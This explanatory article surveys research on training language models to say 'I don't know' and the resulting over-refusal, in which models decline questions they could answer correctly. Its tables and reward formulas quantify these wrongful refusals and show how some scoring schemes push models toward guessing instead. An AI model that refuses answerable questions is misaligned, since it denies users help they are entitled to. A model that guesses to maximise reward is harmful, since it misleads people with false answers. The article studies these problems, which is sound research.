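# Training language models not to refuse questions they can answer

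## Why models taught to say "I don't know" refuse questions they can answer

When a question concerns a fact that a large language model never learned, the model usually gives a fluent answer anyway, and that answer is often false. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. Training the model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, which is called refusal or abstention, reduces the number of false answers. But the model also begins to refuse questions that it could have answered correctly. Several training methods are meant to undo this side effect without bringing the false answers back.

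Models also refuse harmful requests. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that these refusals share part of their internal mechanism with refusals based on a lack of knowledge, but safety refusals are a separate subject.

### How refusal-aware tuning works

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set out the basic recipe. A model acquires nearly all its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning, a shorter stage of further training, then shows it questions paired with correct answers. Some of those answers are facts that the model never picked up in pretraining, and yet the training pushes it to produce an answer every time. No example shows it that "I don't know" is a possible reply. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such training teaches models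 to guess, and proposed fitting the data to what the particular model already knows:

1. Put every training question to the model before any tuning, and compare its answer with the reference answer.
2. Where the model was right, keep the reference answer.
3. Where the model was wrong, replace the reference answer with a statement of ignorance, such as "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the combined data.

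In later studies, "refusal-aware tuning" mostly refers to this procedure. Zhang and colleagues used the replacement in step 3 only in a variant, R-Tuning-R, which drew on 16 stock phrases such as "It is not known". Their main version kept every reference answer and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. They preferred this version partly because replacement discards correct answers the model could still learn from.

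Models of three sizes trained with R-Tuning-R refused more than 97% of the time on three collections of unanswerable questions, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal. But a model that refused everything would score 100% on such a test, so checking whether the models also refuse questions they can answer requires questions that have answers.

### Six outcomes and three rates

Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on what the model would have answered. Studies usually estimate this by asking the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its replies, and counting how often it is right. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly often enough to pass the study's cutoff, and as unknown if it has an answer but the model falls below the cutoff. The model can answer either kind correctly, answer it wrongly or refuse.

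| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known question** | The normal case | A slip | Wrongful refusal |
| **Unknown question** | A lucky or occasional hit | The typical hallucination | The refusal that training aims for |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the refusal rate is the share it declines. The three add up to 100%, so a model that refuses more can lose accuracy even if it gives no more wrong answers.

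Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, filled in most of this grid for Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023. They tested it on 11,313 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and used a strict cutoff that counted a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were correct. The model knew 45.05% of the questions. After refusal-aware tuning, it answered 28.57% of all questions correctly and 6.00% wrongly, and refused the remaining 65.43%. Most refusals were of unknown questions, as intended (46.19% of the test). The rest (19.24% of the test) were of known questions, so the model wrongly refused about 43% of the questions it knew.

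The same figures show how much the results depend on the cutoff between known and unknown questions. The model answered 28.57% of the test questions correctly, but the known questions it did not refuse made up only 25.81% of the test, so at least 2.76 points of its correct answers must have come from questions labeled unknown. A question that a model gets right nine times in ten is labeled unknown here, and refusing it counts as a success.

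Some studies define accuracy differently. Zhang and colleagues divide correct answers by the number of questions answered, leaving out refusals. By that measure, R-Tuning-R raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 41.41% to 57.47% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with test questions from the same subjects as the training data. But the tuned model answered only 42.52% of the questions, so it got about 24.4% of the whole test right, 17 percentage points less than before. Much of that loss was guesswork, since the published figures imply that the untuned model correctly answered about 31% of the questions the tuned one refused, and blind guessing among four options gives 25%. Open-ended questions are a better test of how many known answers a model loses, because guesses are rarely right.

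### How much accuracy the tuning loses

The best-known figures for the damage come from that experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, where accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures at the start and calls the problem over-refusal. These are historical results on a small 2023 model. The starting figures are the shares of questions that passed the ten-out-of-ten cutoff. The untuned model would also have got some of the other questions right, so its real accuracy was probably higher and the fall steeper.

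Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, giving the same model the same test before and after tuning. They trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with four refusals for every answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, repeated the comparison on somewhat newer models and averaged the results over four question-answering benchmarks. They used a far more lenient rule, labelling a training question "I don't know" only if none of 256 sampled answers was correct, but accuracy still fell sharply.

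| Model | Test | Accuracy, before and after (%) | Hallucination rate, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | TriviaQA | 54.0 → 41.3 | 46.0 → 18.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 66.8 → 45.4 | 33.2 → 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of four | 22.7 → 9.8 | 61.4 → 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of four | 32.1 → 19.9 | 53.1 → 33.5 |

Wrongful refusals explain only part of the loss. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on ordinary data, with no answers replaced by "I don't know", and its accuracy dropped to 55.0%. More than half of the 21.4-point loss thus appeared without any training to refuse. Wei and colleagues found a similar drop in Llama-3.1-8B, to 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.4 points. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of short answers can apparently harm a model's recall by itself, and a method that only discourages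 refusals may not repair that harm.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a more direct check, asking the model each refused question a second time with a prompt that tells it to always answer. If the second reply is correct, the refusal was probably wrongful, and if it is incorrect, the refusal didn't lose a correct answer.

When Wei and colleagues supplied retrieved documents with each question in a parallel set of runs, the drop almost disappeared. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 38.6% to 37.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 37.7% to 40.1%. Wrongful refusal therefore seems to be mainly a problem when models answer from memory. Larger models may also suffer less from it. Cheng and colleagues found wrongful refusals on 10.78% of the test questions with Llama-2-70B-chat, against 19.24% with the 7B model. They usually used the saved version with the lowest validation loss (prediction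 error on held-out data), but for the 70B model that version tended to refuse many known questions, so they used the one from the end of training. Choosing a final model by validation loss alone could therefore produce an over-cautious one.

Zhu and colleagues blame the training labels, which can give nearly identical questions opposite targets and can go out of date as the model changes during training. Their method, CRaFT, selects training data to address both problems. Other researchers keep the labels and change the kind of training.

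### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO

*R-Tuning* uses supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model a question and one target reply, then adjusts its parameters to make each token of the target more probable given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this token-by-token learning with methods that work on whole replies and show the model which reply is better and which to avoid. Refusal-aware data pairs known questions with their correct answers and unknown ones with "I don't know". No example shows that refusing a known question is a mistake, so the model has to learn which questions to refuse from the targets alone.

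Direct preference optimization, or DPO, can supply the missing examples. It trains on pairs of replies to the same question, with one reply marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed each update to raise the probability of the better reply and lower that of the worse one, with larger updates for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Comparison with a frozen copy of the starting model keeps the tuned model from drifting too far. Unlike earlier preference methods, DPO doesn't need a separate reward model to score replies. The pairs can rank a correct answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for unknown ones. Cheng and colleagues built both kinds of pairs, sampling the replies from a model they had already fine-tuned on half of their data.

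With group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, there are no ready-made replies to copy or compare. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the method for training on mathematics problems: *DeepSeekMath* (2024) samples a group of replies to each question from the model itself, 64 at a time in the original work, and scores each one. The training then computes, for every reply,

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

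Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every reply in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, and that training makes a reply more likely if it scores above its group's mean and less likely if it scores below. If the model writes four replies to a question it mostly gets right, with two correct, one refusal and one wrong, the mean is 0.25. The correct answers become more likely, the refusal loses a little probability, and the wrong answer loses the most. If the model writes three wrong replies and one refusal to a question it cannot answer, the mean is −0.75, and only the refusal scores above it. The same scoring therefore discourages refusals on questions the model often gets right and encourages them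 on questions it keeps getting wrong. Wei and colleagues point out that if the reward had only two values, a refusal and a wrong answer would score the same, so training could not favor one over the other.

### What a recovered answer costs

When a fix makes a model refuse less, some of the new answers will be wrong. Dividing the number of extra wrong answers by the number of extra correct ones gives the wrong answers added for each correct one. For example, if a fix removes ten refusals and the model answers six of those questions correctly and four incorrectly, the ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. In published results, this ratio is the rise in the hallucination rate divided by the rise in accuracy, so a study has to report both.

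Whether 0.67 is acceptable depends on the use. It may be fine in a trivia game but far too high in a medical service. Composite scores merge the rates into one number using a fixed weight for errors, and that weight determines in advance whether 0.67 counts as acceptable.

Any fix can be compared with going back to the untuned model, which recovers all the lost accuracy but restores all the wrong answers that the tuning had removed. By the figures in the table above, this adds about 2.2 wrong answers per correct answer recovered for Llama-2-7B, 3.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.93 for Llama-3-8B, where the tuning removed slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. Sending a random share of the questions to the untuned model recovers part of the accuracy at the same rate, with no new training. A training method is worthwhile only if it adds fewer wrong answers per correct one,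 and on Llama-3-8B the invented fix, at 0.67, would pass only narrowly.

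## Choosing how a wrongful refusal should be scored

Reinforcement learning scores every reply, so developers must decide how far below a correct answer to score a refusal, and whether to score it above a wrong answer. In *Learning When Not to Answer*, Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) introduced the ternary reward, with separate values for a correct answer, a refusal and a wrong answer. Their system, which predates today's chat models, moved step by step through a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking entities such as France and Paris, and could choose "no answer" instead of an entity. When a refusal received the same reward as a correct answer, the system learned to refuse everything. After trying various values, the researchers settled on 10 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −0.1 for a wrong answer.

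### The answering threshold

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −L and a refusal r. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, and refusing earns r. Answering therefore pays when

p > (r + L) / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. Only the position of the refusal between the other two scores matters, so scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the same threshold as 1, 0 and −1. With L = 1, the formula gives these values:

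| Score for a refusal | Answering threshold | Wrong answers per correct one at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| −1 | 0 (always answer) | No limit |

The last column relates the scores to the number of wrong answers that accompany each recovered correct answer. Questions that the model gets right with probability p produce (1 − p)/p wrong answers for every correct one. Lowering the refusal score from 0 to −0.5 should therefore make the model answer questions that produce between 1 and 3 wrong answers for every correct one. Conversely, someone who will accept at most 0.67 wrong answers per correct one needs a threshold of 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 0.6, which with L = 1 means a refusal score of 0.2.

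Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* that can be used to check the formula. They trained two small models with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones −1, and they varied the score for refusing.

| Score for a refusal | Answering threshold | Refusal rate, Granite-3.3-2B (%) | Refusal rate, Qwen-3-4B (%) |
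|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100 | 41 |

Blind guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 0.25 refusing never scores better on average than guessing, and neither model refused any questions. Lowering the refusal score from 0 to −0.5 raised Qwen's accuracy from 55.7% to 60.6% and its hallucination rate from 27.0% to 39.3%, or 2.5 extra wrong answers per extra correct one. For Granite the ratio was 1.3, and both ratios fall in the predicted range of 1 to 3. But lowering the score from 0.3 to 0 gave Qwen 2.2 extra wrong answers per extra correct one, when the predicted maximum is 1. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

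The formula assumes the model can estimate its chance of answering correctly and has tried both answering and refusing often enough to learn which scores higher. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite refused only 0.03% of the time before training. After GRPO with a refusal score of −0.25, it never refused, because there had been almost no refusals to reinforce. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the same model to refuse problems it had got wrong and then applied GRPO, it refused 44.4% of the test problems with a refusal score of −0.5 and 96.1% with a score of 0. How often a model refuses before reinforcement learning can therefore matter as much as the scores.

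Godin and colleagues saw a similar gap. Their scores put the threshold at 0.1/10.1, or about 1%, yet the system refused 41.5% of the questions in a public dataset. These refusals lowered accuracy only from 24.75% to 23.45%, which suggests that the system would have got about 3% of the refused questions right. With more than 14,000 entities to choose from, most of those guesses would have had almost no chance of being right. When they cut the score for a correct answer to 1.25, the threshold rose to only 7.4%, but the system answered just a fifth of the questions and got half of those right. By the same calculation, it could have answered nearly a fifth of the refused questions correctly, so in this case it was refusing too much by the standard of its scores.

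### How the scores work within a GRPO group

A refusal scores above the mean of its GRPO group exactly when it scores above the mean of the attempted answers, because the group mean lies between those two scores. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works this out for the scores that TruthRL also uses, which are +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, a refusal is above the group mean when fewer than half of the attempted answers are correct.

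The table shows three ways of scoring a group of eight replies to one question, and the advantage each kind of reply gets. The group has one correct answer, three wrong answers and four refusals.

| Scores (correct, refusal, wrong) | Group mean | Correct answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | −0.25 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| +1, −1, 0 | −0.375 | +1.98 | −0.90 | +0.54 |
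| +1, −1, −1 | −0.75 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

All three schemes reinforce the correct answer. Scoring correct answers +1, refusals 0 and wrong answers −1 also reinforces the refusals, which is sensible for a question the model gets right in only one attempt out of four. If refusals score −1 and wrong answers 0, the three wrong answers also become more likely, whereas if both score −1, only the correct answer does.

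The schemes differ more when the group has no correct answer, only four wrong answers and four refusals. The first scheme then reinforces refusing, and the second reinforces the wrong answers. Under the third, every reply scores the same, so the model learns nothing. Scoring a refusal below a wrong answer therefore does the most damage on questions the model cannot answer.

Changing the refusal score also changes the advantage of correct answers, because every reply is compared with the same mean. In the first row of the table, raising the refusal score from 0 to 0.5 lifts the mean to 0 and cuts the correct answer's advantage from 1.89 to 1.26. Pan and colleagues call this effect coupling. In their single training run, adjusting the refusal score to each question's difficulty gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than a fixed score of 0.

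### The objection that such penalties teach guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep hallucinating because the usual scoring makes guessing the best policy. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so only a guess has a chance of earning a point when the model is unsure. The paper proves that under such scoring refusing is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that never admits uncertainty will outscore an otherwise identical one that does, so developers who select and tune models for high scores will end up with models that guess when unsure.

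The argument is mainly about evaluation, but it also applies to training rewards. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala recommended that post-training, the stage after pretraining, penalize errors more than "I don't know". A reward that scores refusals below wrong answers does the opposite, and encourages guessing even more than the benchmarks do.

The same team later measured how much the choice of score matters. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a simple safeguard, which had the model answer twice and refuse if its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the score also subtracted 1 for each wrong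 answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Removing the safeguard would therefore recover the lost correct answers but add roughly two to four wrong answers for each one, depending on the model.

The objection holds for uniform scores that rank refusals equal to or below wrong answers. However, a refusal can score below 0 and still score above a wrong answer. Such a penalty makes the model less cautious, but with L = 1 and a refusal score of −0.5, it should still refuse any question it has less than a 25% chance of getting right.

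### Penalizing refusals only where an answer was possible

Training can penalize only the refusals that were mistakes. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) does this with questions labeled answerable or unanswerable. An unanswerable question might lack a number needed for the calculation. On answerable questions, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. On unanswerable questions, only a refusal earns any reward.

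The difficulty is that the model doesn't see the label. It has to decide from the question alone, so a penalty meant for answerable questions also affects how it treats the others. A simplified version shows by how much. Let a correct answer score 1, any wrong answer 0, a refusal of an unanswerable question 1 and a refusal of an answerable one −k. If q is the probability that the question is answerable, and p the probability of a correct answer if it is, then

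- answering earns qp on average
- refusing earns (1 − q) − qk on average
- refusing pays when q < 1/(1 + p + k).

With p = 0.6, raising k from 0 to 1 lowers the cutoff from 0.625 to 0.385. The best reply changes from refusing to answering for questions the model gives a 38.5% to 62.5% chance of being answerable. In that range, each correct answer gained comes with 1.7 to 3.3 wrong answers, many of them to questions that had no answer.

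Liang and colleagues give only 0.3 for refusing an unanswerable question, and the full 1.0 if the model also correctly identifies what is missing. Ignoring a separate formatting bonus, a model that never identifies what is missing should refuse only when q is below 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6 + 1), or about 0.16. If it identifies what is missing four times in five, the cutoff rises to about 0.35. Without the penalty, the trained model refused 36.2% of answerable test questions instead of 20.4%.

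However, some answerable questions, such as some hard mathematics problems, have answers the model will never find. Under these scores, refusing such a question earns −1 and any wrong answer earns 0, so training favors a guess, and the objection from Kalai and colleagues still holds in these cases. Penalizing refusals only when the model knows the answer avoids this problem, but it requires labels that reflect what the model can do.

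Those labels will contain errors. Suppose a share e of the questions the model cannot answer are mislabeled "known", and the model cannot tell which ones. Refusing such a question then scores 1 − e(1 + k) on average, and guessing scores 0, so guessing is the better choice once e exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is half of these questions when k = 1, but only a quarter when k = 3 and a tenth when k = 9. The opposite error, labeling a known question "unknown", rewards the wrongful refusals that the training was supposed to remove.

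Automatic grading is one source of such errors. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared graders with hand-checked labels on 240 replies. A 30-billion-parameter language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of them, and a simple text-matching rule on 83.8%. Pan and colleagues used a smaller judge, which had matched human annotators 82.3% of the time in earlier validation. Even small error rates can add up over repeated answers. If a grader independently accepts each wrong answer 3% of the time, and one accepted answer in ten is enough to label a question "known", then 26% of the questions the model always gets wrong will get that label. At k = 3, this is enough to make guessing worthwhile. A stricter cutoff would remove nearly all of these errors, but would label as unknown more questions that the model usually gets right.

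The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes errors are spread evenly. Lucky guesses are much more common on yes-or-no questions than on questions about exact dates. If most of the mislabeled questions are of one recognizable kind, the model can learn to guess on that kind even when the overall error rate is low.

A safer design scores every refusal above every wrong answer. For example, a correct answer could score 1, a wrong answer −1, a refusal of an unknown question 0 and a refusal of a known question −0.5. The answering threshold is then 0.25 if the model is certain that the question is labeled "known", 0.5 if it is certain of the opposite, and somewhere between if it is unsure. Label errors can lower the threshold, but if a mislabeled question produces only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals still score higher. The drawback is that this scheme discourages wrongful refusals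 less than a penalty of −1 would.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A single penalty set during training gives the model a single level of caution, but different uses need different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues propose instead telling the model with each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. Moon points out that the wording in the 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.

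If models followed such instructions, developers would have little need to train them with a separate penalty for each use. Most of the evidence so far suggests that they don't. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models of the time that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. On school mathematics, medical and advanced science questions, the models typically refused less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% wrong. The four newer models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues refused more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

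Moon separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording, testing 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. The models responded to the mention of refusing as an option, and hardly at all to the threshold. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they refused 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased refusals, but it lowered the refusal rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

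The models' poor sense of how likely they are to be right does not fully explain this. In a follow-up test, Moon gave them a candidate answer, told them how likely it was to be correct and asked whether they would give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, reached 0.46, but its refusals of ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

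Earlier studies that Moon cites found broadly similar results. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models refused more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o refused 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. Wang and colleagues found that refusal rates barely changed with the stated penalty. Zong and colleagues found that models responded much more to a reward for refusing than to a penalty for errors.

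Penalties fixed in training have a clearer effect than penalties stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, scoring a correct answer 1 and a refusal 0, with a different error penalty for each copy. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised refusals from almost none to 34.4%. They also trained one model on a mixture of penalties, each stated in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match the copies trained with a single penalty.

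Moon had mixed results with a similar idea, using supervised fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model. After training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold not used in training. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made both versions answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

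Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. On average, this kept 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, so the refusal rate now rose with the threshold. But the conversion did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the result at 0.75 was worse than refusing everything.

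## Labeling which questions the model can answer

Refusal-aware tuning and rewards that penalize only mistaken refusals both require knowing which questions a particular model can answer. Datasets don't include this information because it differs from model to model, so researchers have to measure it. How they measure it determines how many answerable questions are given "I don't know" as the training target.

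### From sampled answers to labels

*R-Tuning* tests each question once. Researchers usually extend this recipe by sampling several replies to each question from the untuned model and grading them against the reference answer. If the share of correct replies falls below a cutoff, they set the training target for that question to "I don't know".

The labeling rule can determine whether a model is trained to answer a question or to refuse it. A question that the model answers correctly six times in ten, for instance, becomes a refusal example under the rule of Cheng and colleagues, which requires ten correct replies out of ten. It remains an answer example under the rule of Wei and colleagues, which requires only one correct reply in 256, because the chance of 256 wrong replies in a row is practically zero.

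The two rules differ more than they seem to. A question has an even chance of passing the first if each reply has a 93% chance of being correct, and of passing the second if that chance is just 0.27%. If the model used these probabilities as thresholds for answering, questions right at the threshold would get 0.07 wrong answers per correct one under the first rule and about 370 under the second. Few users would want either. The comparison is rough because Wei and colleagues sampled with less randomness, which makes replies more alike.

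With small samples, a moderate cutoff can mislabel questions by chance. If the cutoff is five correct replies out of ten, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time will still fall short of the cutoff about one time in six.

The replies also have to come from the model that will be trained. When Cheng and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on labels made for Mistral-7B, its correct answers fell from 28.57% of the test to 18.35%, and its wrongful refusals rose from 19.24% to 27.68%. With labels made for Baichuan2-7B, it answered 8.85% correctly. Both sets of labels contained many "I don't know" targets, which probably explains part of the decline in performance.

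### Where to put the cutoff

Cheng and colleagues tested every cutoff from one in ten to ten in ten. At higher cutoffs, the tuned model refused more and gave fewer correct answers, so lowering the cutoff is the simplest way to recover accuracy. They still favored a high cutoff for truthfulness because their "truthful rate", the share of correct answers plus the share of refused unknown questions, rose with the cutoff.

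That measure probably favors strict cutoffs because of how it is defined. Suppose the model gets a question right two times in ten. At a cutoff of one in ten, the question counts as known, so the model fails if it refuses and usually fails if it tries to answer. At a cutoff of ten in ten, the same question counts as unknown, so refusing it is a success.

In another experiment, they trained a single model on the labels from all ten cutoffs, with a line before each question stating how confident the model should be. This worked, unlike most of the prompted thresholds described earlier. At each level, the model gave about as many correct answers as a model tuned separately for that cutoff. At the strictest level, it answered 27.36% of the test correctly, against 28.57% for the separate model. The method therefore made the cutoff adjustable without retraining, but it did not increase the number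 of correct answers at any given level of caution.

Some newer methods use two cutoffs. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), which trains a model using its internal activations, counts a question as known if at least seven replies are correct and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. It drops the questions in between, which would include one with six correct replies out of ten. The remaining examples are cleaner, but the model gets no training on questions it answers correctly about half the time.

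*Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) keeps the middle group and trains the model toward the correct answer on those questions, on the assumption that the model has the knowledge but is unsure of it. It trains the model to say "I don't know" only on questions below the lower cutoff. But if that cutoff is very low, the middle group will include questions the model mostly gets wrong, and training on those may encourage guessing.

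### How CRaFT selects its data

CRaFT, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, addresses two faults in labels based on correctness alone.

Zhu and colleagues call the first one "static conflict". A model may correctly answer when a film came out but not when its sequel did. Its internal representations of the two questions are almost the same, yet it is trained to answer one with a date and the other with "I don't know". To measure this, they counted how many "I don't know" questions had a representation with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to that of a question with a factual target. Such pairs were common in several combinations of model and dataset.

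The second fault is dynamic conflict. Fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, so a question may become answerable during training while its training target stays "I don't know". After a short round of tuning, Llama-3-8B improved on 69% of the MMLU questions on which it had started below 50% correctness. That figure exaggerates the problem, because correctness on multiple-choice questions is the probability the model gives to the right option, and even a tiny rise counts as improvement. On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of ten replies that are right, only 12% of such questions improved.

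When Wei and colleagues added known/unknown labels to their ternary reward, average accuracy with retrieved documents fell from 44.4% to 42.1% and hallucinations did not decrease. They too suspect that the labels were outdated, because they had been fixed before training. Some later methods recompute the labels during training.

CRaFT works as follows:

1. Measure the correctness and the certainty of the model's answers to each question. For open-ended questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning between pairs of the ten replies. For multiple-choice questions, it is the negative entropy of the option probabilities, which is highest when one option has all the probability.
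2. Run "rehearsal training": fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly and with high certainty, then measure every question again. These examples should add no new facts, so any change shows the effect of tuning itself.
3. Among the questions below the correctness cutoff, discard those whose correctness rose after the rehearsal.
4. Keep the answers to the above-cutoff questions with the highest certainty. From the remaining below-cutoff questions, take those with the lowest certainty and replace their answers with "I don't know".
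5. Tune the original model on the result, with four refusals for every answer.

Two questions can have the same correctness but different certainty. Suppose the model answers each question correctly in six of ten replies. If the four wrong replies to the first question are identical, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of replies agree. If the four wrong replies to the second all differ, only 15 pairs agree, so its certainty is lower.

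Zhu and colleagues argue that certainty also changes more smoothly than correctness between similar questions. Their proof is weak because it assumes that the probability of the right answer can jump, when only the choice of top-ranked answer can. A more likely reason for the smaller number of conflicts is that step 4 leaves out questions of medium certainty, much as a double cutoff leaves out questions of medium correctness.

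The published pseudocode for step 3 keeps only questions whose correctness fell. If a question has no correct replies, its correctness cannot fall any further, so the pseudocode, taken literally, would exclude the questions the model most clearly cannot answer. A figure caption in the same paper describes the more sensible rule given above.

### What CRaFT recovered

The table compares CRaFT with tuning on plain correctness labels, and with versions of CRaFT that use only the certainty step or only the rehearsal step. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the hallucination rate, in percent. For each model, Zhu and colleagues trained on MMLU for the first two tests and on TriviaQA for the other two, so the results on ARC-c (a science exam) and Natural Questions show how well the training carries over to new material.

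| Model and test | Plain labels | Certainty only | Rehearsal only | Full CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 | 39.7 / 31.0 | 38.4 / 32.1 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-c | 55.8 / 38.1 | 51.4 / 32.3 | 52.5 / 32.9 | 54.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 / 18.3 | 45.2 / 20.5 | 38.5 / 15.7 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 16.2 / 27.6 | 21.2 / 38.8 | 14.6 / 22.1 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
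| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 | 57.5 / 15.3 | 62.1 / 18.4 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-c | 79.4 / 16.2 | 75.8 / 14.9 | 78.2 / 17.3 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 / 13.2 | 49.1 / 18.0 | 43.0 / 11.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 17.2 / 25.6 | 22.3 / 41.6 | 15.8 / 23.5 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

Full CRaFT lowered accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a remedy for over-refusal. The largest change was on MMLU with Llama-3-8B, where the model refused more questions than before, accuracy fell by 10.6 points, and the hallucination rate fell by 12.0. Their composite score still rose from 20.4 to 34.0, because on this test it weights a wrong answer about twice as heavily as a correct one.

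The method seems to improve the choice of which questions to refuse. On Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell by 0.4 points while its error rate fell by 5.2 points. In a separate test with 3,000 rehearsal questions instead of 1,000, the same model answered 41.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly and 14.7% incorrectly. Its accuracy was almost as high as with plain labels, and its error rate was 3.6 points lower.

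Using the rehearsal step alone lowered accuracy in every comparison, although removing outdated refusals should make a model answer more. This is probably because the number of refusal examples was fixed, so another "I don't know" question replaced each one discarded.

Only the certainty step recovered a noticeable number of answers, and only on open-ended questions. The next table gives the number of extra wrong answers per extra correct one, alongside the same ratio for going back to the untuned model.

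| Model and test | Extra correct (points) | Extra wrong (points) | Cost per recovered answer | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
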